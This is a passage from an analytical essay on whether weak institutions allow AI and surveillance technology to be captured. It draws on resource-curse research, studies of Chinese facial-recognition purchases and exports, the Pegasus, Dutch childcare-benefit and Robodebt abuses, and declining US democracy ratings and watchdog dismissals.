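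Other studies using fixed effects have reached different conclusions. Torvik cites work by Silje Aslaksen in which oil still impeded democracy and resource wealth was still associated with corruption. The corruption finding is probably the most useful here, because corruption is much closer to capture than growth is.

Haber and Menaldo's result, even if correct, does not refute the main claim about AI. They asked whether resource wealth corrupts institutions, whereas the claim about AI is that weak institutions let someone capture it. That could be true even if oil has never brought down a democracy.

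### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the resource curse to AI. Some oil states neglect schools and roads because their revenue comes from oil and not from taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect something similar once AI can do most work more cheaply than people can. Governments and companies would get their income from AI and lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, who would also lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Their proposed remedies include spreading AI's capabilities widely and strengthening democratic institutions.

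The intelligence curse is an argument by analogy, and it uses a different mechanism from the one in Mehlum and colleagues' model. It attributes the harm to powerful people who no longer need anyone else, whereas the model attributes it to talented people who try to grab resource wealth. Evidence that oil encourages grabbing therefore lends the argument little support. The argument is closer to the theory that oil frees rulers from depending on their citizens, which Haber and Menaldo dispute.

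The analogy with oil fails in several ways, some of them reassuring. Oil mostly brings in money from abroad, whereas businesses at home can use AI to produce more. In the formula above, a technology that doubles both resource income and productive profit, from 20 and 80 to 40 and 160, leaves the required λ at 0.2. AI would make grabbing more tempting only if the income people can seize grew faster than the income they have to earn. That probably depends on how many companies can supply good models and how hard they compete.

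How easily a resource can be seized also matters. *The Resource Curse and Its Potential Reversal* (Boschini and colleagues, 2012) calls this property "technical appropriability". AI is easy to seize in some ways and hard in others. A thief who copies a model does not deprive the owner of it, which makes a monopoly harder to keep. But the data centres that run the largest models are expensive, conspicuous and few, and a government could seize them much as it might seize an oil field.

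AI also differs from natural resources in where it is found. Zambia has a lot of copper, but many of the companies that build the most advanced AI are in the United States, which scored 0.98 on Mehlum and colleagues' index. Their formula implies that a windfall would not harm a country with that score. However, no country above the 0.93 threshold had resource exports of more than 18% of national income, and the country with that share, New Zealand, grew more slowly than any of the others. The data therefore include no case of a country with very strong institutions and a very large windfall, so the formula's prediction would be a guess if AI came to supply half of such a country's income.

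The comparison with oil may understate the risk in one respect, because oil money cannot replace soldiers and police officers, while sufficiently advanced AI might.

### Police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) investigated in *AI-tocracy* whether the Chinese authorities buy facial recognition to control unrest, whether it works, and whether the purchases help the companies that sell it. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. They also searched about three million government contracts and identified 28,023 that public security bodies had signed with facial recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

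The team compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself from one quarter to the next, and controlled for changes that affected the whole country. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation), its police bought roughly 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police do not seem to have been planning them anyway.

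Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get closer to cause and effect. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped to predict whether unrest broke out in a given prefecture. Thunder should not directly influence what the police buy, so differences in unrest caused by the weather resemble an experiment. This method gave an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, larger than the simpler estimate. However, the method divides the data at random, and the median effect was 0.24 when the team repeated it with 100 different random starting points. Unrest appears to affect police purchases, and the size of the effect is probably closer to the simpler estimate.

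It is harder to find out whether the technology suppresses unrest. Police buy the most facial recognition where they have had unrest, so a naive comparison might make it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead studied unrest during weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. In prefectures whose police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. This result is fairly fragile. In the basic version it narrowly misses significance at the 5% level, though it reaches that level once the team allows for differences in population. AI and high-resolution cameras together had more than twice the effect of AI alone, and cameras without AI had no clear effect.

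The team found no significant effect on unrest from AI in public hospitals, schools and banks. Such an effect would be expected if prefectures with more police AI had less unrest simply because their governments were more capable. Past unrest and city leaders' hopes of promotion did not explain the link between police AI and lower unrest either, and the link remained after an adjustment for police hiring. Still, local officials chose how much AI to buy, and they may have recruited more informants at the same time, which would not appear in the data.

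The study is also somewhat relevant to the fear that AI will replace people who could stop an abuse by refusing to take part. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits did desk work instead of patrols. These changes fall far short of an automated police force, but they go in the expected direction.

The companies benefited too. Within two years of its first police contract after a period of high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (49% more) than it otherwise would have, about five of them for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export also tripled. Contracts from other government bodies in places with similar unrest raised software output less, although one version of this comparison, which adjusts for company and contract size, is too imprecise to show a difference. Beraja and colleagues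 describe a cycle in which spending on repression funds innovation, which then makes repression more effective. They do not think, however, that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

These findings are evidence that a government facing few checks wanted this technology when people protested, and the technology seems to have been useful to it. The study cannot show what an independent court would have changed, because no Chinese prefecture has one. The contracts also do not state their purpose, and police use facial recognition to catch thieves as well. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they infer a political motive from the timing.

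### The trade in surveillance AI

National institutions do vary in the team's second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (April 2025 version). Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. They started with a bibliography from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched surveillance companies' websites and press coverage of the companies. Research assistants checked each deal. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

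Most of the analysis covered only the world's 100 largest economies. The researchers used Polity, a long-running rating of political regimes, to class 48 as mature democracies and 52 as autocracies or weak democracies. Rich countries import more of everything, so the researchers compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products, such as those related to robotics and genomics. This comparison can identify a country that buys little advanced technology in general but a fair amount of surveillance AI.

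| Comparison | Estimate in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Extra tendency of autocracies and weak democracies to import surveillance AI | 3.3 (0.7) |
| Extra tendency of China to sell it to them | 22.2 (10.3) |
| Extra tendency of the United States to sell it to them | −1.5 (7.7) |
| Extra chance that they buy from China in a year with one standard deviation more unrest | 7.3 (4.1) |

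The estimates in the first three rows are relative to mature democracies and to other advanced products. An estimate is normally considered statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so the first two are significant and the third is indistinguishable from zero. Neither Chinese aid nor American companies' restrictions on sales explain China's pattern. IBM, Microsoft and Google adopted some restrictions from 2018 onwards, but China's earlier deals were already skewed towards less democratic buyers, though less strongly.

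The result on unrest narrowly misses statistical significance in the basic version of the analysis and narrowly reaches it when the team allows each country its own trend over time. Several other comparisons make the result more believable. Unrest was not associated with more imports of American surveillance AI or of other advanced Chinese products, and mature democracies did not buy more from China when they had unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies did import more Chinese weapons during unrest.

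The finding closest to the claim about weak institutions concerns elections. Beraja and colleagues scored each country on matters such as whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether voting was peaceful, and compared the scores from 2005–2007 with those from around the end of the 2010s. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more Chinese AI imports in years of high unrest was associated with a fall of 0.56 in the score. That is a large fall, since the typical spread among such countries is about 0.6.

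At least three explanations fit that result. A president might buy a face recognition system and use it to harass opposition organisers, making the next election less fair. Or he might first pack the election commission and then buy the system because nobody is left to object. Or mass protests might frighten him into doing both at once. Only in the second explanation do weaker checks lead to capture. Beraja and colleagues favour something like the third and say their estimate does not show that the imports affect institutions.

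The limited evidence on timing gives the second explanation little support. In another test, the team looked at election quality in the two years after the imports and again found a decline. This order of events fits an explanation in which surveillance comes first, but a president consolidating power step by step could also produce it.

When autocracies and weak democracies imported surveillance AI from the United States in years of unrest, their elections also deteriorated by a similar amount, though this estimate is less certain. Leaders can apparently get such tools from companies based in a democracy.

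The paper also reports that of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that imported little. But if imports made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time.

### Democracies as customers

Mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals each for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. For "smart city" systems, which often combine cameras with software to watch streets and traffic, the figures were 14.7 and 6.4. The typical mature democracy in the sample has an economy about three times as large as that of the typical country in the other group, which may explain much of the gap, and a few heavy buyers pull up the average. Even so, having this technology is a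 poor indicator of the health of a country's courts.

Among 45 mature democracies, importing the same Chinese products during unrest was not associated with any consistent decline in elections. The estimates are slightly positive in some versions of the analysis and slightly negative in others, and most are very imprecise. The contrast with the weaker group resembles the interaction in the resource studies, and it is what the strong version of the claim would predict. It is limited evidence for that claim, however, because no one knows whether the technology caused the decline in the weaker group.

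Counting deals also misses what matters most about them, which is who can use the technology and under what limits. Suppose two cities buy the same camera system. In one, a detective needs a judge's permission to search for a face, while in the other, the interior minister's staff can look up anyone who attended an opposition rally. The database would record one deal for each city, though only the second system is open to capture. Beraja and colleagues know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so a pilot project can count as much as a national network. They also rely on public announcements, which would not cover secret purchases like the phone spyware that Poland and Hungary acquired.

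A more direct test would use police search logs to see whether officers looked up politicians, journalists and protesters more often after courts or watchdogs had weakened. But the police forces that misused searches are the least likely to release their logs.

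## Do strong institutions prevent technology abuses or correct them?

In four countries, journalists, courts and official inquiries have uncovered at least part of the record of how the state misused its technology. Hungary and Poland bought the phone spyware Pegasus while their governments were weakening courts and watchdogs. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as benefit cheats, and Australia's Robodebt scheme billed hundreds of thousands of people for debts they did not owe. In the World Justice Project's 2023 rule-of-law ranking of 142 countries, the Netherlands came 7th, Australia 13th, Poland 36th and Hungary 73rd.

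A country's institutions could be good at preventing abuses and bad at correcting them, or the reverse. They **prevent** an abuse when they stop officials from starting it, by blocking the plan or making them fear the consequences. They **correct** an abuse when they expose it, end it, compensate the victims and punish the people responsible.

None of the four systems was advanced AI. Pegasus breaks into phones, Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and only the Dutch authority used a model that learned from data.

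### Pegasus in Hungary

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets its operator read a phone's messages and files and turn on its microphone and camera. The investigative outlet VSquare traces Hungary's purchase to October 2017, when a parliamentary committee met in private to consider letting the intelligence services buy equipment without a public tender.

The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled in 2016, in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, that Hungary's secret surveillance lacked proper independent control. A ministry published draft amendments in August 2017, but they never reached parliament, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU, 2024). The justice minister, rather than a judge, therefore continued to approve most surveillance for national security. Hüttl (2026), in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik*, reports that the justice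 ministry received 6,129 new requests for surveillance of every kind between January 2017 and July 2021, or about five per working day. The minister at the time said that her ministry only checked the legal prerequisites and that her undersecretary signed the approvals, according to Telex's *What is Hungary's procedure for secret surveillance?* (2021).

Hüttl says the lack of control over secret surveillance has been unresolved since the transition to democracy. Viktor Orbán's government therefore did not create the whole problem, but it failed to fix it after a court had pointed it out.

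In July 2021 the Hungarian newsroom Direkt36, working with more than 80 journalists in other countries, reported that over 300 Hungarians' phones were possible targets of Pegasus spyware. Technical experts at Amnesty International, which published *The government must provide a meaningful response to the Pegasus scandal* (2021) the same day, confirmed several infections. The known targets include journalists, businesspeople and lawyers critical of the government, but nobody outside the security services knows how many phones they hacked.

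Hungary's interior minister said that the services had carried out no illegal surveillance since May 2010, when Orbán returned to power. Daily News Hungary's *Spyware scandal* reports that the head of the data protection authority looked at about 100 permits and found them all "legitimate and justified". Both men may have been right about Hungarian law. HCLU's *The Hungarian Government does everything to cover up the Pegasus affair* argues that surveillance in Hungary can breach fundamental rights and still comply with the letter of the law.

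Victims had no success with other institutions. The Constitution Protection Office, the main domestic intelligence agency, rejected all 270 requests for access to classified material between 2018 and May 2022, according to HCLU. The courts sided with the services, and the Constitutional Court held that it could not overrule them. HCLU's lawyers expected to lose most of their cases but brought them because each might reveal a few facts about how the system worked.

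Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Magyar took office in May and dismissed four heads of the secret services at once. On 4 December he announced that an investigation of the Constitution Protection Office had found 40 cases with possible legal consequences, according to the Slovak broadcaster ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026). Journalists, influencers and politicians may be among the targets. The findings are still classified, but Magyar wants a parliamentary committee to release parts of them, according to Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice*. Neither outlet mentions Pegasus, so it is unclear how many of the 40 cases involve it.

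Prosecutors are also looking into an alleged secret-service operation against Tisza while it was in opposition. In November they passed part of that case to the National Bureau of Investigation, which will consider suspected espionage and unauthorised surveillance, according to ma.hu's *Kémkedés gyanúja miatt is nyomoznak a Gundalf-ügyben* (2026).

New leaders have not made the security services much more open. Szabolcs Panyi, a journalist whose phone Amnesty's experts found infected with spyware in 2021, is suing for his surveillance files. In August the Constitution Protection Office refused him again, this time under a head appointed by the new government. Panyi says government sources describe a strong tendency within the services to protect present and former colleagues, according to Népszava's *Panyi Szabolcs kikérte a róla szóló megfigyelési anyagokat, de nem járt sikerrel* (2026).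 As of late July, the justice minister still authorised most national-security surveillance.

### Pegasus in Poland

Poland's Law and Justice (PiS) government also bought Pegasus in 2017, partly with money from the Justice Fund, which exists to help victims of crime. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau used it on hundreds of people. They included Krzysztof Brejza, who managed the opposition's 2019 election campaign, and the surveillance also reached the wife and daughter of Donald Tusk, now prime minister, according to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026). State television broadcast messages from Brejza's phone, and a court later ordered the broadcaster to apologise.

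Poland formally required a court to approve each use of Pegasus, a safeguard that Hungary lacked. In its defence, PiS says that the bureau used Pegasus only with court approval, against people it had legitimate reasons to suspect, and that the country needed the tool to fight crime. Magdalena Sroka, a member of the present governing coalition who chaired parliament's inquiry, replies that officials manipulated the facts in their applications. She says there were no grounds for using Pegasus on a judge, a prosecutor, the former mayor of Sopot or Brejza, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* (2026). If she is right, the judges were independent enough to refuse but lacked the information they needed to do so.

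Some officials objected. Sroka told parliament that several services thought Pegasus unsafe and that the police concluded in 2017 that Polish law gave no basis for using it. That July Bogdan Święczkowski, then a senior prosecutor, issued a legal opinion that the police could use such software under certain conditions. Other agencies' reluctance had little effect once one bureau was willing to operate the system.

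Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found the first infected Polish phones in December 2021. PiS was still in government, and its prosecutors did not pursue the people responsible. The fullest official account before the change of government came from a European Parliament committee that spent a year examining spyware across the EU. Its *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023) concluded that Poland had built a surveillance system "designed to keep the ruling majority and the government in power", as Notes From Poland (2023) reported. But the committee could only make recommendations, and according to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026), its report contained no binding consequences for governments that had misused spyware.

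PiS lost its majority in October 2023. The new parliament opened its own inquiry, and prosecutors formed a dedicated team in April 2024. By 1 December 2026, the prosecutors had granted 44 people victim status and named nine suspects, including former heads of the anti-corruption bureau, the police and two security services. The parliamentary committee had sent prosecutors another eleven notifications of suspected crimes. A former deputy justice minister faces an indictment.

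Even so, people from the old government have slowed the process. The former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, fled to Hungary in December 2025 and received asylum from Orbán's government. After Orbán's defeat he moved to the United States, and Poland has requested his extradition. Święczkowski, the author of the 2017 opinion, later became president of the Constitutional Tribunal, which in 2024 ruled the parliamentary inquiry unconstitutional. The judges have now suspended him in a separate matter and lifted his immunity, but the dispute over who may sit on the Tribunal continues.

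The investigation also found a problem relevant to AI systems that companies run for governments. Smalley (2026) reports in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* that Poland's Internal Security Agency found the bureau "did not have full control" of Pegasus. Only NSO controlled the server that infected phones, and it had the technical means to see the data. Poland's justice minister has not said whether the company looked. NSO also barred Poland from using the system against six countries that Sroka listed, including Israel, the United States and Russia, but it set no such limit for Polish opposition politicians.

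### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's Data Protection Authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

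The model flagged parents for checks, but the worst harm came afterwards, when officials reclaimed the whole allowance over small errors. A parent who received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own contribution might owe all €10,000. If officials suspected her of bad faith, they would also refuse her a normal repayment plan. The authorities have since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Child protection services took more than a thousand of their children into care, though nobody has established how many of those placements the debts caused.

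Several checks failed. Parliament had demanded toughness after a 2013 scandal about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that it had wronged a group of about 300 families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her memo. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same families' treatment that August, but he could not compel anyone to act.

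Matters finally changed because a few people persisted. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented families for years. Reporters from the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws took up the story, as did two MPs, Renske Leijten of the opposition and Pieter Omtzigt, whose own party was in government. The junior finance minister resigned in December 2019.

A parliamentary committee reported a year later in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that officials had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority because the state has immunity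 for its official tasks.

A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), examined the wider anti-fraud policy. The committee concluded that the legislature, the executive and the judiciary had all failed to protect people, and warned that it could happen again.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual figures from the tax office, and where it had no better information, it assumed people had earned the same amount each fortnight.

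A student might work for half the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, then claim benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system would count that A$500 as undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits and send her a bill, although she had reported everything correctly. She would then have to prove the bill was wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before.

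Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. At its peak, the automated system started about 20,000 reviews a week. Officers who might have noticed that a debt made no sense no longer looked at most cases. Altogether, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

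Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that the proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose this legal doubt. It also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, began ruling in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department kept using averaging and did not appeal, which would have meant arguing the point in public. The Commission also found that officials misled the Ombudsman when he investigated.

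Recipients, charities and reporters made the errors public within months of the national launch in 2016, but the scheme ran until November 2019. By then Victoria Legal Aid had brought test cases in the Federal Court, and the Solicitor-General had advised the government that it would lose. The government conceded the second case, and in 2020 it announced refunds. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

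The Commission came only after a change of government in 2022. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. The public service commissioner later found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. Those still employed faced penalties such as fines and demotion. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate six referrals, then reversed that decision in 2025.

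### Prevention and correction compared

| | Hungary | Poland | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the technology did | Broke into phones | Broke into phones | Scored parents for fraud risk | Calculated false debts |
| Known scale of harm | Over 300 possible targets | Hundreds of targets; 44 with victim status | About 40,000 parents | About 433,000 people |
| Check that should have stopped it | Independent authorisation, which did not exist | Courts, allegedly misled | Courts and parliament | Legal advice, tribunal, Ombudsman |
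| Who exposed it | Journalists, Amnesty | Citizen Lab | Lawyer, Ombudsman, journalists, MPs | Recipients, charities, journalists |
| From start to exposure | About 4 years | About 4 years | 4 to 5 years | 1 to 2 years |
| From exposure to official admission of wrongdoing | Nearly 5 years | About 2 years | 2 to 3 years | Nearly 3 years |
| Did the responsible government admit it? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
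| Compensation | No general scheme | No general scheme | At least €30,000 each | Refunds and settlements |
| Punishment | Investigations open | Nine suspects, one of the accused indicted | Resignations | Some officials disciplined |

Strong institutions did not prevent the Dutch and Australian abuses. Both governments acted unlawfully for years, and both harmed far more people than the spyware did. These numbers do not fairly measure severity, since a benefits agency deals with millions of people while a spy service picks its targets. But a country with good courts can evidently run an unlawful automated system on a large scale.

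The strong institutions also did not reliably expose abuse sooner. Robodebt became public quickly, probably because every victim received a letter. Dutch families also knew they were in trouble, but each thought the problem was theirs alone, and the pattern took about as long to emerge as the secret use of spyware in Hungary.

The countries differed more in what happened after the abuses were exposed. Dutch and Australian ministers ended the schemes and started repaying people while the same parties were still in power. In Hungary and Poland, journalists and researchers had done their work just as well, but no court, prosecutor or parliamentary majority acted decisively on their findings until voters changed the government. Polish victims waited two years and Hungarian victims nearly five, and much of the difference in waiting time is due to when the elections were held.

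In these cases, strong institutions mainly made it more likely that the harm would be repaired. They did much less to punish individuals, which weakens deterrence. A Dutch or Australian official considering a similar scheme can expect that someone will eventually uncover it and that taxpayers will bear most of the cost. Poland has more senior officials under criminal suspicion than either country, but prosecution there began only when the suspects' opponents took power. A future leader might conclude that the way to avoid prosecution is to never lose an election.

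### Factions and bureaucracies

The comparison has an obvious flaw, because both abuses in the countries with weakening checks served a faction, while both in the countries with strong checks were largely bureaucratic failures. The Polish bureau's surveillance of an opposition campaign manager could directly help the ruling party. Poland's current justice minister has also suggested that the buyers of Pegasus wanted compromising material on their own party colleagues, according to Gazeta.pl's *Żurek ujawnia kulisy zakupu Pegasusa*. In the Dutch case, nobody gained power from the ruin of families in Eindhoven.

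The line between capture and other abuses is not perfectly clear. Dutch and Australian politicians wanted to look tough on fraud, and Robodebt was expected to produce large savings for a minister's budget. The Royal Commission found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. But the money went to the treasury, and officials did not select victims for their politics. Robodebt therefore mostly falls outside the definition of capture used here, while the use of Pegasus in Poland meets it if Sroka's account is right.

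The Dutch and Australian cases are therefore weak evidence on whether strong institutions prevent capture. A better test is what other countries did with the same spyware. NSO told members of the European inquiry in 2022 that it had sold to 14 EU governments and had ended two of the contracts. The newspaper *De Volkskrant* reported that year that Dutch intelligence had used Pegasus against Ridouan Taghi, the leader of a drug gang. Since 2018 an independent board has had to approve such hacking by the Dutch services in advance, and no evidence has emerged that they used Pegasus on the opposition.

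That is some evidence that strong institutions prevent factional abuse, but it is weak because abuse is often secret and counts miss unknown victims. Some countries with healthier courts are also exceptions. Monroy lists Spain and Greece alongside Hungary as places where spyware reached politicians, journalists or lawyers. Spain's intelligence service had a judge's approval for the 18 Catalan separatists it admitted monitoring, so that case may be closer to a dispute about the law than to capture.

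Prevention matters more for factional abuse than for bureaucratic failure because factional abuse can target the people who would correct it. Robodebt did not disable the Federal Court, and the Dutch tax authority had no hold over Omtzigt, but the known Pegasus targets included a campaign manager, a judge, a prosecutor and investigative journalists. Hüttl makes a similar point about sources, who may stop talking to journalists if they fear that the services will identify them. Poland and Hungary recovered, to the extent that they have, because their elections could still remove a government. A more capable tool in the same hands might have made that less likely, and a country that relied on correcting abuses afterwards would then have had no remedy.

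Four cases can't show how often institutions prevent or correct abuses. All four became famous because somebody uncovered them, so they leave out abuses that stayed secret and plans that a cautious lawyer stopped early. Those stopped plans would include most of the successes of prevention. The Dutch and Australian responses also look better than they might have after a spying scandal, because money is easier to return than privacy. Much of the evidence about Poland and Hungary now comes from governments that defeated the people they are accusing. A fairer study would cover every government that bought a given tool, including those with no scandal, and have an independent inspector in each country review who was targeted.

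## Are checks weakening where advanced AI is built?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, so the strength of checks in those two countries matters most. China's rulers already faced few checks when the technology arrived. The United States had many, but three well-known ratings show a decline, though its size varies widely among them.

### Three ratings

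V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, surveys scholars and country experts about elections, checks and balances and civil rights, as Pew Research Center explains. A statistical model then allows for the fact that some experts are stricter than others. V-Dem's liberal democracy index combines E, an adjusted score for elections and political freedoms, with L, a score for the courts, the legislature and equality before the law:

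index = 0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL

Half the index's weight is on the product of E and L, so weak courts reduce how much good elections add to a country's score. If E stays at 0.8 while L falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the index drops from about 0.79 to 0.59.

The actual American score fell by almost that much in one year, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the drop was about three times as large as the next largest, and the United States now ranks 51st of 179 countries. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class the country as a liberal democracy.

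Freedom House, an American nonprofit, has analysts answer 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, each worth up to four points. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* still rates the United States "Free" but gives it 81 out of 100, down from 84 the year before. That is the lowest American score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*.

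The World Justice Project, also American, relies more on ordinary people. It asks households around the world about their experience of police, courts and officials, and also surveys lawyers and other experts. In 2025 it ranked the United States 27th of 143 countries overall and 36th on constraints on government powers.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy index (0 to 1) | About 0.85 in 2015, 0.57 in 2025 | About 0.04, with little change |
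| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 in the 2016 edition, 81 in the 2026 edition | 16 in the 2016 edition, 9 in the 2025 edition |
| World Justice Project rank | 19th of 102 in 2015, 27th of 143 in 2025 | 71st of 102 in 2015, 95th of 142 in 2024 |

In the latest year the United States lost about a quarter of its V-Dem score, three points on Freedom House's scale and one place in the World Justice Project's ranking. These drops probably differ in size partly because each index measures something different. When a president sacks a watchdog, experts will change their answers about checks on the executive, but a family in Ohio will not notice any difference at the county court. A country's rank can also stay steady while its score falls. The United States was just inside the top fifth of the World Justice Project's list in both 2015 and 2025, yet the organisation's *In the US, Weakened Rule of Law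 Persists* (2023) describes a long-term decline in its score since 2016.

Some of the decline has little to do with presidents. The United States ranked 112th of 143 countries in 2025 on whether people can find and afford civil justice, more than 40 places lower than in 2015, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (2025). Someone whose benefits were wrongly stopped by an algorithm needs access to civil justice to challenge the decision.

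### Are the experts biased?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng tested for democratic decline using facts that anyone can count instead of expert judgments. These facts included how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders get around term limits and how many journalists are in prison. On these measures, they found little sign that the world had become less democratic over the previous decade.

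Little and Meng offered two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that counts miss, or the experts may have become more pessimistic. An expert who reads about backsliding every day might lower a country's score for an event that would have passed without comment in 2005. Little and Meng argued that the evidence for a real decline rested heavily on expert judgment, but they did not claim to have ruled one out.

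V-Dem's researchers, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied that the countable indicators cover only part of democracy, mostly the electoral part. Data on election results would not show that a government had filled a court with loyalists before winning a fair vote. This is a strong reply, because election data would miss the small legal steps that Bermeo described. But if the countable indicators miss these steps, the experts' judgments about them are also harder to check.

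Weitzel and colleagues used only observable facts to predict what the expert ratings should be. They found at most a modest global decline, which began later than some indices suggest. Freedom House's ratings fitted the observable facts worst.

For the United States, the most useful reply came from Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys American political scientists. Its researchers looked for signs of bias among the experts and found none. Those who had coded for V-Dem, or who complained about American democracy on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than their colleagues. The whole profession could still share a bias, and American political scientists lean heavily to the left, so V-Dem's exact figure of 0.57 deserves some caution.

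This whole argument predates 2025, and most of it concerns world averages. The United States looks healthy by Little and Meng's main measure, since the party holding the White House lost it in both 2020 and 2024. But their preference for countable evidence is also useful for studying the past two years, because the number of people who hold certain watchdog posts is public.

### Inspectors general

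On 24 January 2025, four days after his inauguration, President Donald Trump fired 17 inspectors general. They included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Each received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason.

A president may dismiss an inspector general, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason for each dismissal. Trump gave neither. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked him for both, but CBS News reported that they had received no response by September. The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025). Government lawyers argued that the president needed no cause and did not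 have to wait.

Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that Trump could then send Congress the notice and lawfully remove them a month later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that she then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case resumed in July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare for a ruling on the remaining issues, mainly back pay.

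Under the earlier deterrence formula, detection was certain, but the penalty, if one ever comes, will be some back pay from the Treasury. A future president who wants to remove an inspector general can see that ignoring the notice requirement carries almost no penalty for him.

The inspector general offices still exist, with their auditors and acting heads, and Trump has nominated replacements. The Senate had confirmed one by September 2025. One nominee, Anthony D'Esposito for the Labor Department, is a former Republican congressman. A new inspector general may do the job well, but he has seen what happened to his predecessor. This matters for AI because much of the government's use of it is out of public view. If a veterans' hospital system ranks patients with a faulty model, or an official uses a fraud detector to look up an opponent, the inspector general's staff are among the few outsiders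 with a right to see the records.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews federal counterterrorism programmes, including secret surveillance, for their effects on privacy. It should have five members from both parties. In January 2025 the White House told the board's Democratic members to resign or face dismissal, and it fired two who refused, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member remained, Beth Williams, who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

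With fewer than three members, the board has no quorum. It cannot open or close projects, but its staff may continue work it had already approved, The Record reported. The board had spent several years on one such project, a study of facial recognition at airports, but could not publish its report without a quorum, according to Tech Policy Press's *Watching the Watchers*.

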